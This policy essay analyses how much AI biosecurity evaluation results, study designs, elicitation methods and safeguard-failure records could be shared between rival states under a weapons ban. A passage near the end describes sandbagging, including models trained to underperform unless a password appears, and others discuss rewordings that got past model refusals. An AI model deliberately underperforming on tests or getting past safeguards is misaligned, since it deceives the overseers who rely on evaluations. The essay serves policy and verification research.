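States could do more with scores than small groups could. A government with a secret weapons programme might use the results of expert trials to decide whether its scientists should work with AI models, and at which stages. Anthropic says in the Mythos Preview card that it is uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons work by people who already have the expertise. But such a government can learn more by testing a model with its own scientists, because it knows their skills and can set them the real task.

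It can also test its rivals' models. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, published results for 18 models, nine of them American, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). One was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released seven weeks before the lab finished its evaluations. The lab sorts models into a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone that calls for stronger safeguards and a red zone in which development or deployment should stop. It placed no model in the red zone. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before making a firmer claim.

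Those biological and chemical tests were question benchmarks, not controlled trials. They still show that a Chinese institute can produce scores for American models without asking an American company for a test file, and that it was willing to publish a risk level for Chinese models, since eight of the 18 came from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Shanghai AI Lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers cyberattacks and four other areas but no longer covers biological and chemical risks.

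American developers test Chinese models too. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans for a biological weapons task using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection chose Kimi K3 as the baseline because it wanted to know what releasing Beam would add to the help already available. A comparison with internet search alone would have overstated Beam's contribution.

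Governments also have intelligence about one another's weapons programmes, and they publish some of their conclusions. In its annual report on compliance with arms control agreements, the US State Department has for several years judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes, and it has raised concerns about Chinese research. Reports like these cover a government's intentions and activities, not what an AI model can do. A score would therefore add knowledge of a rival's technology, which matters for checking compliance with a ban but does not help anyone make a weapon.

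### Versions that outsiders cannot test

How much news a score contains depends on which version of a model the developer tested.

| Version tested | Could a rival state test it? | Could a small group? | What a score adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Yes, including without safeguards | Yes, with some skill | Mostly saves effort |
| Public version of a commercial model | Yes, by buying access | Yes | Mostly saves effort |
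| Commercial model without safeguards | Only by getting past the safeguards or stealing the model | Only by getting past the safeguards | An estimate of the model's full ability |
| Unreleased model | Only by stealing it | Very unlikely | News that the ability exists and may soon be on the market |

Anthropic's current models show the difference between the second and third rows. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity have to apply for Mythos. A foreign laboratory that bought access to Fable would often be refused when it asked about the subjects that matter most. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that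 when Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards on an earlier version, Fable 5, in August, it cut blocked requests by about 85 per cent but continued to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic's own testers do not face these refusals. They ran most of the human trials for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on versions without safeguards, so the cards contain results that a rival could not have obtained by buying access. Since Anthropic published these results anyway, it evidently considers a summary of what an unsafeguarded model can do safe enough to release if the model itself stays protected.

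That condition may not hold against a determined government. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic accepts that a sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing its trained parameters. It did not think such states were making this a priority. A high score might change their minds, or help them decide which company to steal from. This is the most plausible way a bare score could help a state weapons programme, and it is a reason for care with unreleased models. The effect is probably small, since a thief would want the most capable model for many other purposes and can usually guess which companies have it.

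News about an unreleased model also goes out of date quickly if the developer plans to sell it. The cards for Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 appeared in June, September and November, so a score leaked before a release might give a rival a few months' notice. That notice could be much longer for a model that a company keeps for its own use, and under a ban the other state would have most reason to ask about those models.

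A developer can report on unreleased models without disclosing every detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models and refers to one system only as "Model 2". A similar report to another government could give a risk level for each unreleased model but omit its name, exact scores and expected release date. A thief would learn less about what to steal, although the other government would also have less to check.

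### Positive and null results

The case for withholding a score is stronger when the result is positive, meaning that the testers found uplift. A null result doesn't encourage attackers and may deter some of them. But whether a result counts as positive depends on the standard used. Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet, which is a positive result. However, they averaged 4.3 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided to treat the result as notable only if the average was below 1.8, so by that standard it was negative. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross Anthropic's threshold for help with novel weapons, but complains that the company has not made clear what numbers would have crossed it.

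Zhang and colleagues had a clearly positive result: people with little training can use a model to perform at or above expert level on some tasks. They acknowledge that revealing this creates an attention hazard, but they decided to publish anyway. They argue that concealing the finding would hide a rapidly changing risk and hold back the rules, training and access controls needed to deal with it. They published aggregate results and left out operational detail.

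The finding in the same paper most likely to encourage an attacker may be that 89.6 per cent of the participants who used models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. A would-be attacker could infer that the models will cooperate, which might matter more to someone wavering than an odds ratio would. It is also the finding that developers most needed to know. It concerns models from 2025, and developers have changed their safeguards since, so its value to an attacker has probably fallen faster than its value as a warning.

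Zhang and colleagues do not estimate how many people their paper might attract, and as the al-Qaeda memo showed, the attention term is very hard to measure. Still, the first announcement that AI models can help with dangerous biology should attract more notice than the twentieth. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models, has publicly reported that Claude went from below to comfortably above expert level on the virology benchmark within a year. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, though not with novel ones. After statements like these, one more positive score of the same kind adds little for an attacker to notice, although a first announcement that a model had crossed the threshold for novel weapons would add more.

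Null results are easier to publish. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the ethical risks of publishing the Active Site trial and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum, which argues for caution in its brief, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board. But a null result can do harm if people trust it too much. A government that read "no significant difference" as "no uplift" might put off improving its defences, even though the trial would probably have missed a doubling of the odds.

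If developers publish reassuring results and withhold worrying ones, outsiders can soon infer which results were worrying. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models would produce a worrying result, and that developers publish nine in ten of the reassuring results and none of the worrying ones. They would withhold 28 results, of which 20 are worrying. A rival that sees no result for a particular model should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that the result was worrying from 20 per cent to 71 per cent. Hostile readers would learn most of what withholding the score was supposed to hide, while everyone else would lose the chance to check it. A developer can avoid this by deciding before each test how much it will report, and reporting that much whatever the result.

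## Whether study designs give away a plan

A state that receives a score will then ask for the study design. Most of a design describes how to measure an ability and would not help an attacker, but the threat models, grading rubrics and question sets can contain much of what is in an attack plan.

### Participants and statistics

Attackers learn little from a description of participants' backgrounds and pay, since they already know their own skills. Hong and colleagues report that nobody in the Active Site trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and that participants received hourly pay plus a bonus for completing the study. An inspector needs such facts to judge whether the participants resembled the novices in the threat model. No check depends on participants' names, however, and a hostile state might use them to try to recruit experts who had taken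 part in a red-team exercise.

The analysis plan is even more useful to an inspector, and it would not help anyone make a virus. Hong and colleagues changed their main statistical test because so few participants finished. They also lowered the threshold for success in one task to a fifth of its original level, because the materials they had supplied limited what anyone could achieve. Changes like these can turn a positive result into a null one. The paper states that the researchers made both changes before the analysts knew which participants had used models, so a reader can see that they did not choose the rules to fit the result.

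### Threat models

Whether a threat model is harmless or dangerous depends on how much detail it gives. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, includes sample wording for a public version. The sample describes a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and assumes that specialised laboratory technique is a major barrier for many such groups. A reader learns whom the testers are worried about and roughly what they think holds those people back. The six stages of an attack that Anterola and colleagues published reveal about as much.

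A fully specified threat model might name the agent, list the steps in order, give the source of each material and identify where an attacker would most need help. That outlines an attack, and whoever wrote it has probably already discarded the routes that would not work. A novice would gain most from it. A state with its own weapons scientists could write something similar, although it might still learn which routes a rival considers most promising.

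Benchmarks can reveal part of such an outline indirectly. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing tasks that match the steps of one path to harm, so that the scores together show how far along the path a model could get. The paper's own benchmark covers three steps. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) divides bacterial threats into a hierarchy, from broad categories down to individual tasks and queries. Any attacker could guess the top-level headings, such as "acquisition" and "production". The lower levels need more protection because they break those headings into specific problems to solve.

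### Grading rubrics

In the clock trial, a rubric could require only that a repaired clock keep time to within ten minutes a day, or it could award points for each correct action, in order. A beginner who got the second version would have instructions for the repair.

The security company Gray Swan tested Reflection's Beam model with rubrics based on steps. Each rubric had five or six weighted criteria worth 18 points in total, and an answer needed 13 points to pass. The criteria covered the parts of a workflow that a useful answer must include. Reflection's general description of this system is fairly harmless, but a completed rubric would show a reader what belongs in a plan and, through its weights, which parts matter most.

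Rubrics could also help someone who has several plans but cannot judge them. Suppose a model has given an attacker ten plans, only one of which is sound, and the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of carrying out a sound plan. If the attacker picks a plan at random, the chance of success is 0.1 per cent. A rubric that reliably identified the sound plan would raise it to 1 per cent. That gain of 0.9 percentage points is close to the 1 point that the earlier worked example assumed for an elicitation method. Few rubrics would be so reliable, since testers do not carry out the attacks they grade, but a detailed rubric deserves more protection than a score.

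Testers can avoid giving away a plan by grading outcomes, as Hong and colleagues mostly did. Their paper also shows how many participants reached each intermediate step, which nearly ranks the steps by difficulty, but those steps are routine in biotechnology.

Another solution is a generic rubric. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 15 experts to rate a model's answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. They published all five scales, which would fit almost any subject, while the sensitive knowledge stayed with the experts. That makes the grades harder to check, because another country's experts might disagree about the same answer. The researchers discarded any rating more than a quarter of the scale away from the median, although they report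 that this moved the medians by less than 2 per cent. An inspector would want to see some graded answers as well as the scales.

### Proxy tasks and sample questions

With a proxy task, testers can publish their method without publishing the dangerous version of the task. Hong and colleagues used harmless organisms and kept the tasks biologically unconnected, so that completing all of them would not produce anything dangerous. They gave participants an objective for each task but no procedure, since finding one was part of the test. The published task descriptions therefore mostly state what counts as success.

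Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a question benchmark that uses low-risk organisms as proxies for dangerous ones. Experts chose 15 organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones, wrote 60 full laboratory protocols for them, and turned the protocols into 400 multiple-choice questions. Meta published this method and its model's score of 43.6 per cent, but kept the questions private. The most sensitive part of such a design may be the key that matches each proxy to the dangerous organism it stands for, because a reader with both the key and the protocols could infer protocols for the dangerous organisms. An inspector might have to see the key to check that the proxies were well chosen, since a score on a bad proxy means very little.

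Some test builders distrust proxies. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues point out that the public record on agents with a history as weapons differs from the record on other organisms, so a model trained on it could do better or worse with the real agent than with its proxy. Their benchmark of 1,010 questions therefore includes real agents. To reduce the hazard, they supply no answer key, and they prepared versions with placeholders for the names of agents and places. The researchers came from two consultancies, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, and the latter also helped Meta build its proxy benchmarks. The disagreement is therefore probably more about the best design for a particular test than about whether the hazard is real.

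Replacing a hazardous detail with a placeholder gives limited protection, because a reader can fill it in. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing one example question from a benchmark and redacting hazardous details such as the name of a virus. A single question reveals little even without the redaction. But Nemesys chose its thousand questions because ordinary search tools do not easily answer them. The full set, arranged by stage of an attack, would show a novice what to ask even if every name were redacted.

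Testers also have a reason unrelated to weapons to keep questions private. A few participants in the trial by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. Developers could train a model on questions they had seen or, under a ban, train it to answer them incorrectly. A state checking a rival's model would therefore want to hide its questions from the rival until the test began.

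Outsiders can still check some of the results of a private test. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, codes each question by subject, scenario and style, and records each question's result without unnecessary operational detail. Readers can use such records to recalculate averages and confidence intervals, or to see whether one group of questions produced most of the score.

### What test builders published and withheld

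The Forum advised against publishing the detailed methods of uplift trials. Less than a year later, Hong and colleagues published theirs at length, and other groups have been similarly open about most of their designs.

| Test | Published | Withheld or not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Tasks, success criteria, changes to the protocol, analysis plan, code | The paper's data statement does not list participants' conversations with the models |
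| Zhang and colleagues | Recruitment, conditions, scores by benchmark, mistakes in running the trial | Operational and instructional detail |
| Liu and colleagues | Tasks, tools, scoring criteria, expert baselines | The prompt for one task |
| Ackerman and colleagues (the Nemesys pilot) | Rating scales, method of analysis, results for nine categories of question | The model's name, the 124 questions with the highest-risk answers |
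| Meta | Names and formats of tests, how experts built its own benchmarks, all scores | The questions in its private tests |

Although the Forum helped to fund the Active Site trial, it had not necessarily abandoned its advice, because the trial used harmless organisms and its main result was reassuring. But Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and published their design anyway. These publications show that several groups of biosecurity specialists considered the hazard and decided that they could deal with it by leaving out particular items. Publishing may still have been unsafe, since any harm might take years to appear or never come to light.

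Their reasons for those omissions vary in quality. Liu and colleagues withheld the prompt for a task about evading a biosecurity control. They acknowledge an attention hazard, but defend the benchmark by saying it tests abilities already documented in public literature. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that this task has no published protocol. Their defence therefore works only for the other two tasks, but the risk from this one is a good reason to withhold its prompt.

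The Nemesys team withheld the name of its model because the model refused only 8.1 per cent of the questions, and the team thought publicising its performance could create an information hazard. The model was open-weight, so nobody could recall it. Withholding the name also made the category results much less useful to an attacker, who can see that the model gave more worrying answers at some stages than at others but does not know which model to use. The Forum's advice on naming models with serious weaknesses only partly supports this decision, because the Forum also favours naming models that are already public, so that outside experts can reduce the risk.

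Meta sorted its chemical and biological tests into public tests, private tests of abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, and private high-risk tests based on workflows for harmful agents or their proxies. It published scores for every group. Because the model is open-weight, another government could download it and repeat the public tests, but it would have to trust Meta's scores on the private ones. If the government's public test scores matched Meta's, that would be some evidence that Meta had reported the private scores honestly too.

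### The Nth Country Experiment

Releasing a finding while hiding the method is much older than AI. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began a secret project to find out whether physicists with no access to classified information could design a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, describes how three physicists with new doctorates produced a design after about three person-years of work. One of them later recalled being told that a bomb built from it would have exploded with a force on the order of the Hiroshima bomb's.

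*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) reports that officials could disclose two unclassified facts, that the experiment had taken place using only open sources and that it had succeeded. Almost everything else was secret. Cleared officials at agencies such as the CIA received a briefing that left out much of the physics, and the calculations went into separate secret reports. This arrangement closely resembles the Forum's three tiers.

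When the Energy Department released part of the summary report in 1995, it removed the list of publications the physicists had used, according to the National Security Archive. The list would have spared a later designer much of the physicists' search through a very large literature, even though every item on it was unclassified and a simple reading of the substitution principle would treat it as harmless. The physicists also said that much of the problem was thinking of the right questions. A detailed threat model or a long question set can save an attacker the same kind of work.

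The laboratory also required the designers and the committee overseeing them to communicate in writing, because an expert's facial expression might have revealed whether an idea was good. Anyone who reads a step-by-step rubric can get that sort of feedback from it.

Secrecy made the finding harder to interpret. W. J. Frank, who helped run the experiment, told cleared officials that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. The experiment's publicly known success was more alarming without that qualification, so in this case publishing a profile of the participants might have reduced the attention hazard. Outsiders also could not assess the physicists' design. The Nuclear Museum notes that two of the laboratory's experts disagreed with some of the physicists' calculations, but redactions hide what they disputed.

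The comparison with AI tests is weakest where testers use proxies. The Livermore physicists were designing an actual weapon, so nearly every detail of their method was hazardous, whereas a trial with harmless organisms produces no weapon design. Their work was also legally secret from the moment they produced it, while AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to withhold. The experiment is a good reason to protect a selected and ordered route to a weapon, but not to hide a sample size or a statistical plan.

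### The H5N1 dispute

In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both. In December it unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and details that would let others repeat the work. It thought a pandemic could do so much harm that the risk of full publication outweighed the benefits.

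The recommendation depended on finding a way to give the full papers to health officials and scientists who needed them. US officials struggled to design a system that complied with export controls and freedom-of-information law. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication after a delay, partly because selective sharing seemed impractical.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publication of the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. It now judged that the revised papers did not appear to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It also gave more weight to evidence that knowing about particular mutations could improve flu surveillance, and to the need for countries to share information about pandemics. The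 US government had just introduced a new policy for overseeing research of this kind.

The board had not necessarily overstated the hazard in December. The papers had since changed, there was no workable channel for restricted sharing, and a third of the members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. The dispute shows that a plan to withhold methods needs a practical way to get them to the people who have to use them.

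It also shows that findings and methods are sometimes hard to separate. The mutations were the main scientific result and what surveillance laboratories wanted to look for, but a hostile virologist would also have wanted to know them. Findings and methods are easier to separate in an uplift trial. Readers can understand Hong and colleagues' success rates, number of participants and analysis plan without seeing a procedure for any of the tasks.

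The audiences also differ. Flu laboratories and health agencies around the world had a claim to the H5N1 papers, and a secret shared that widely would probably have leaked. Under a ban on AI help with weapons, each state might have to show its detailed threat models and rubrics to only a few inspectors, whom the states could agree on in advance. That selective sharing failed in 2012 is therefore fairly weak evidence that a confidential exchange of study designs would fail, although export controls could obstruct such an exchange too.

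## Elicitation details

Two teams can give the same model the same questions and report very different scores, because a score depends partly on how well the testers bring out what the model can do. To judge whether a low score is reassuring, an inspector therefore needs to know how the testers got it. But an attacker could use the same information to get more out of a model, which is why, in the worked example, the content of an elicitation method was rated 1,200 times as dangerous as the content of a score.

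### Why the same model scores low or high

Suppose a model knows a lot about clocks, but its developer has trained it to refuse questions about repairing them. It answers 10 of 200 test questions with the safeguards on and 120 with them removed. Adding a search tool raises the total to 150, and further training on repair manuals, with several attempts at each question, raises it to 180. The testers could truthfully report a score of 5, 60, 75 or 90 per cent.

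Biology studies have differed in much the same way. In RAND's 2024 study, teams of three planned attacks using chatbots with their safety features switched on, and some teams struggled to get past those features. According to Walsh (2024), the researchers then added a team with a lot of experience of language models, and this team scored almost twice as high on average as the corresponding teams. The extra team was also good at interpreting academic literature, so its skill with models may explain only part of its lead.

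OpenAI's trial of the same year, reported in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), gave biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly and gave students the ordinary version. The biologists gained more from the model, but the trial cannot separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of the version they used. Neither version had tools such as web browsing, because of OpenAI's security rules. OpenAI suggests that using the research version may be one reason its conclusions differed from RAND's.

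Removing safeguards does not guarantee a high score. The models in the Active Site trial also ran without safety filters, yet Hong and colleagues suspect that participants did not draw out the models' full capabilities. Participants had four hours of training in using AI models, but 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.

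Scoring rules also affect the results. When Zhang and colleagues tested models alone on one virology benchmark, they counted a refusal as zero. This fairly measures what an ordinary user would get, but it understates what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, however, mentions two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model did better with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because the training that removed its refusals also damaged its abilities. Testing only one version, with or without safeguards, can therefore underestimate a model.

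### How large the effect is

The best recent measurements come mostly from tasks unrelated to weapons. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They let each model read and write more text per task than testers normally allow, and let it submit answers repeatedly.

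| Benchmark | Subject | Gain from a larger budget (points) | Gain from repeated attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap because a larger budget allows more attempts, so adding them would exaggerate the total. The mathematics figures are rough because they come from only 12 problems. Still, a tenfold increase in the budget raised the mathematics score by about 12 points, while a more than 600-fold increase barely changed the medical score. We can't safely assume that a weapons-relevant test would behave like either.

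Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder problems and solved them more reliably. A test with a fixed budget may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last. If two states agreed on a fixed testing procedure, it could become a weaker test every year.

The gain from repeated attempts depends partly on whether the model learns that an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 points without it. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any attempt was right, whereas an attacker would usually have no answer key and would have to work out which attempt to trust. A tester with an answer key may therefore get more out of a model than an attacker could, which is another reason to protect the detailed rubrics in a study design.

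The software around a model can matter just as much. A scaffold is a program that organises a model's work, for instance by making it plan before it acts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks. On the harder tasks, the best scaffold scored 28 percentage points more than the worst with Claude Opus 4.7, but only 6 points more with GPT-5.5. The 28-point gap excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. One scaffold also had different tools from the others, which may account for some of the gap. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this.

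### What an attacker could reuse

The case for secrecy is stronger for elicitation details than for scores or most of a study design. An attacker can't do much with a success rate but can repeat a method, and the tester has already done the slow work of finding out which methods succeed. In the sample report that accompanies *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a red team spends 240 person-hours on ways around an imaginary model's safeguards. That is six weeks of full-time work for one person, and someone less skilled might never succeed.

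The danger is greatest when the testers worked on an open-weight model. An attacker can download the same model, so the method does not have to work on a different one. The developer cannot withdraw the model or fix copies that people already have. With a commercial model, the developer can respond to a leaked method by changing the safeguards, closing accounts or retiring the model.

New elicitation methods can also make an old model more dangerous than it seemed at release. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper on testing elicitation techniques, notes that people have brought out hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. A developer may test an open-weight model carefully and find nothing worrying, and then someone may publish a better method a year later.

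Elicitation methods do not always transfer between models. In Starace's comparison, a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater beat the standard scaffold on harder tasks with Claude models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's models. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* likewise describes current methods as poorly transferable between models and tasks. This should lower the estimated chance that an attacker can use a given method. However, trying a published method on several models takes little effort, and the attacker needs it to work on only one.

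### How much of this is already available

Sceptics can reply that much of the knowledge about elicitation is public. The AI Security Institute lists its main categories of technique on its website, including better prompts, external tools, choosing among several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another. It also publishes a checklist of good practice. Starace released the code and settings for the scaffold comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company's public safety framework that lists further training, prompt optimisation, tools and several models working together. Its reviewers asked for more detail, such as the computing power used for further training.

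A category therefore reveals very little. In the worked example, a full elicitation method was new to 60 per cent of attackers and raised their chance of success by 1 percentage point. Suppose that a statement such as "the model had search tools" is new to 5 per cent of attackers and adds 0.1 points. With the other numbers unchanged, the statement is one 120th as dangerous as the full method, and that estimate is probably too high.

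Elicitation methods also lose value as models improve. The AI Security Institute reports research in which elicitation improved a model about as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. If the effective compute behind freely available models grew, for example, tenfold a year, a newer model without the method would match today's elicited model in about 8 to 16 months. This argument is weaker if the method also works on the newer model, because the attacker then keeps the advantage.

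AI models may soon do some of the testers' work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers asked one model to build a scaffold that would improve another model's score on a hidden benchmark. The first model could inspect a small sample of the questions, try out a scaffold, study the failures and revise the scaffold. As models get better at this, an attacker saves less time by reading somebody else's method. But the first model could measure whether each revision helped, and an attacker without a reliable way to grade answers about weapons would find this process much harder.

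These replies are convincing for general methods, which anyone can already find, but much less so for material that testers made specifically for weapons-relevant tasks. Examples include a training set that improves a model's performance in biology, or a complete set-up for eliciting a particular open-weight model's full capabilities. Such material may be new to most attackers, so testers have good reason to keep it from the public even if most other elicitation details are harmless.

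### How a state could pass by testing badly

Under a ban, a state could hide a dangerous model without inventing a score. It could leave the safeguards on, allow only one attempt per question, withhold tools or hire testers with little experience, and then report the result accurately. Adding questions or participants would narrow the confidence interval around a score that is too low without exposing the problem, because the interval measures only random error, not the effect of poor elicitation.

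Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's model is dangerous. A strong test passes one dangerous model in ten, a weak test passes eight in ten, and both pass every safe model. A pass on the strong test lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2 per cent, but a pass on the weak test lowers it only to about 17 per cent. An inspector who cannot tell which test the rival used should assume a figure closer to 17 per cent, since a state with something to hide would choose the weak test.

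*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that when the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear programmes, it checks that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Similarly, a score from a weak test can be correct, in that the model did get that score, but incomplete because it leaves out most of what the model can do.

Technology can help more with correctness than with completeness. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses running tests inside secure hardware, which could confirm that the tested model is the one in use without revealing the model to the inspector or the questions to the developer. It describes this as nearly solved in theory for basic tests, though existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between rival states. An inspector could also repeat part of a test and compare the results.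 Matching results would show that the first testers reported honestly, but not whether they tried hard enough, because repeating a weak test gives the same low score.

A model may also do worse than it could, even when the testers do their best. Its developer might train it to hide an ability, or the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models, some of them to do badly on certain tests deliberately, and a second team tried to identify those models. Researchers can build such models by training them to perform well only when a password appears in the input. A state could train a model this way, let inspectors test it with standard methods, and still expect a reassuring score.

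A list of categories does not show the inspector whether the testers chose suitable tools or trained the model on good data. A description detailed enough to show this may also be detailed enough for others to reuse, so the details the inspector has most reason to ask for are also the most dangerous to publish. A dishonest state can therefore plausibly claim that its methods are too hazardous to share, because an honest state with strong methods would say the same.

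### What the Forum's compromise would let a rival check

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that elicitation details help readers interpret a score and other testers reproduce it. Many of its experts favoured publishing these details, but there was no consensus, so the Forum suggested as a compromise that developers could publish the effort they had spent, such as the number of hours, and general principles, such as the use of tools. The Forum's brief is not quite consistent on this, since its summary table puts even "high-level" enhancements in the trusted tier.

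The Forum says it is cautious about publishing methods because doing so could help malicious actors by drawing attention to dangerous capabilities. That is an odd reason to withhold methods while publishing scores, since news that a model has reached a "high" risk level should attract far more attention than a note that testers gave it a search tool. The better argument is that somebody could reuse a detailed method, but that does not apply to a general description.

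A rival government is outside the Forum's trusted networks, so it would see only the hours and the principles. From these it could detect some kinds of weak testing but not others.

| Way of testing weakly | Would hours and general principles reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Making no effort at elicitation | Yes, if the state reports honestly |
| Leaving the safeguards on | Only if the principles cover safeguards |
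| Allowing too few attempts or too small a budget | Only if the state gives the figures |
| Choosing unsuitable tools or poor training data | No |
| Training the model to underperform | No |

Hours are a particularly poor guide. A rival cannot easily confirm them, and they measure effort instead of skill. A state could spend a thousand hours on methods it knew would not help. RAND's experienced team did much better than the others. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success at cell culture, the only task where the researchers could test this. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling the budget raised scores by only 0.3 points.

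General principles are somewhat more useful because they give a rival something specific to question. If a state says it tested without tools, the rival can object that any serious attacker would use them. But "we used further training" could describe a thorough effort or a token one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* likewise criticizes reports that mention custom training without describing the data and methods.

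The compromise could go further without giving away a method. A state could report which safeguards were active, how many attempts it allowed, and how the score changed as the budget grew. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results over a range of budgets for scientific reasons, but those results would also help an inspector judge whether the testers had found the model's limit. If the score was still rising when they stopped, they had not. In the institute's hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at the largest budget. A score that has levelled off is some evidence of safety, but a bad scaffold can also hold a model back.

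A state could also show that its testers are competent by having them use the same general methods on a public benchmark with a model that both sides can obtain. The rival could run the same benchmark and compare. If the state's testers got 40 per cent and the rival's got 65, the rival would have good reason to doubt the state's weapons-relevant scores. Passing this check would prove little about a dishonest state, since it could save its best methods for the harmless benchmark.

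The two states could compare their models under one modest, public method without sharing anything sensitive. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga in which changing the scaffold made scores hard to predict but left the ranking of models stable. If that holds, the comparison would work even if the scores were all too low. But in Starace's own results, structured scaffolds helped some companies' models much more than others', so a shared method might favor one country's models.

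None of these checks would catch a model trained to hide its abilities. To catch one, the rival would need to try its own methods on the version without safeguards, ideally in secure hardware that kept the model secret from the inspectors and their methods secret from the developer. The rival could also watch for signs that the state was using a far more capable model than it had declared, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests as a task for intelligence agencies. If the inspectors could test the model themselves, the state would no longer have to reveal its elicitation methods to make its score believable.

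## Failure cases

The two failure cases from the clock trial create different hazards. One is a rewording that got a clockmaker past the model's refusal. Much like a report of a software vulnerability, it shows where a safeguard failed, and anyone who reads it can use it until the developer fixes the safeguard. The other is a note that eleven beginners got stuck at a spring. It identifies an obstacle but gives nobody a way past it. The developer has no safeguard to fix here, because a model that explained springs better would only give more uplift.

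### Failed safeguards before and after repair

A record of a failed safeguard is most dangerous before the safeguard is fixed. Once the developer of a commercial model fixes it, the old method stops working for everyone at once. Some risk remains because a variation may still work, or the same method may work on another company's model.

An open-weight model can't be repaired this way, so the method works for as long as people use the model. The marginal hazard may still be small, because people with some skill can often remove the safeguards altogether, and the method helps only attackers who lack that skill. The hazard falls further when a newer open-weight model offers better help.

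The Frontier Model Forum would keep the specific model and method in its private tier until the developer fixes the flaw or a preset period ends. It gives 12 months as an example.

Waiting for a repair makes sense for commercial models. The one-year limit is harder to justify, because an unrepaired flaw is no safer after a year. The limit could push a developer to act, but the Forum does not present it as a deadline for repairs. For an open-weight model, it would be better to wait until freely available models have overtaken the flawed one, which might take less than a year or much longer.

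### What happens when software flaws become public

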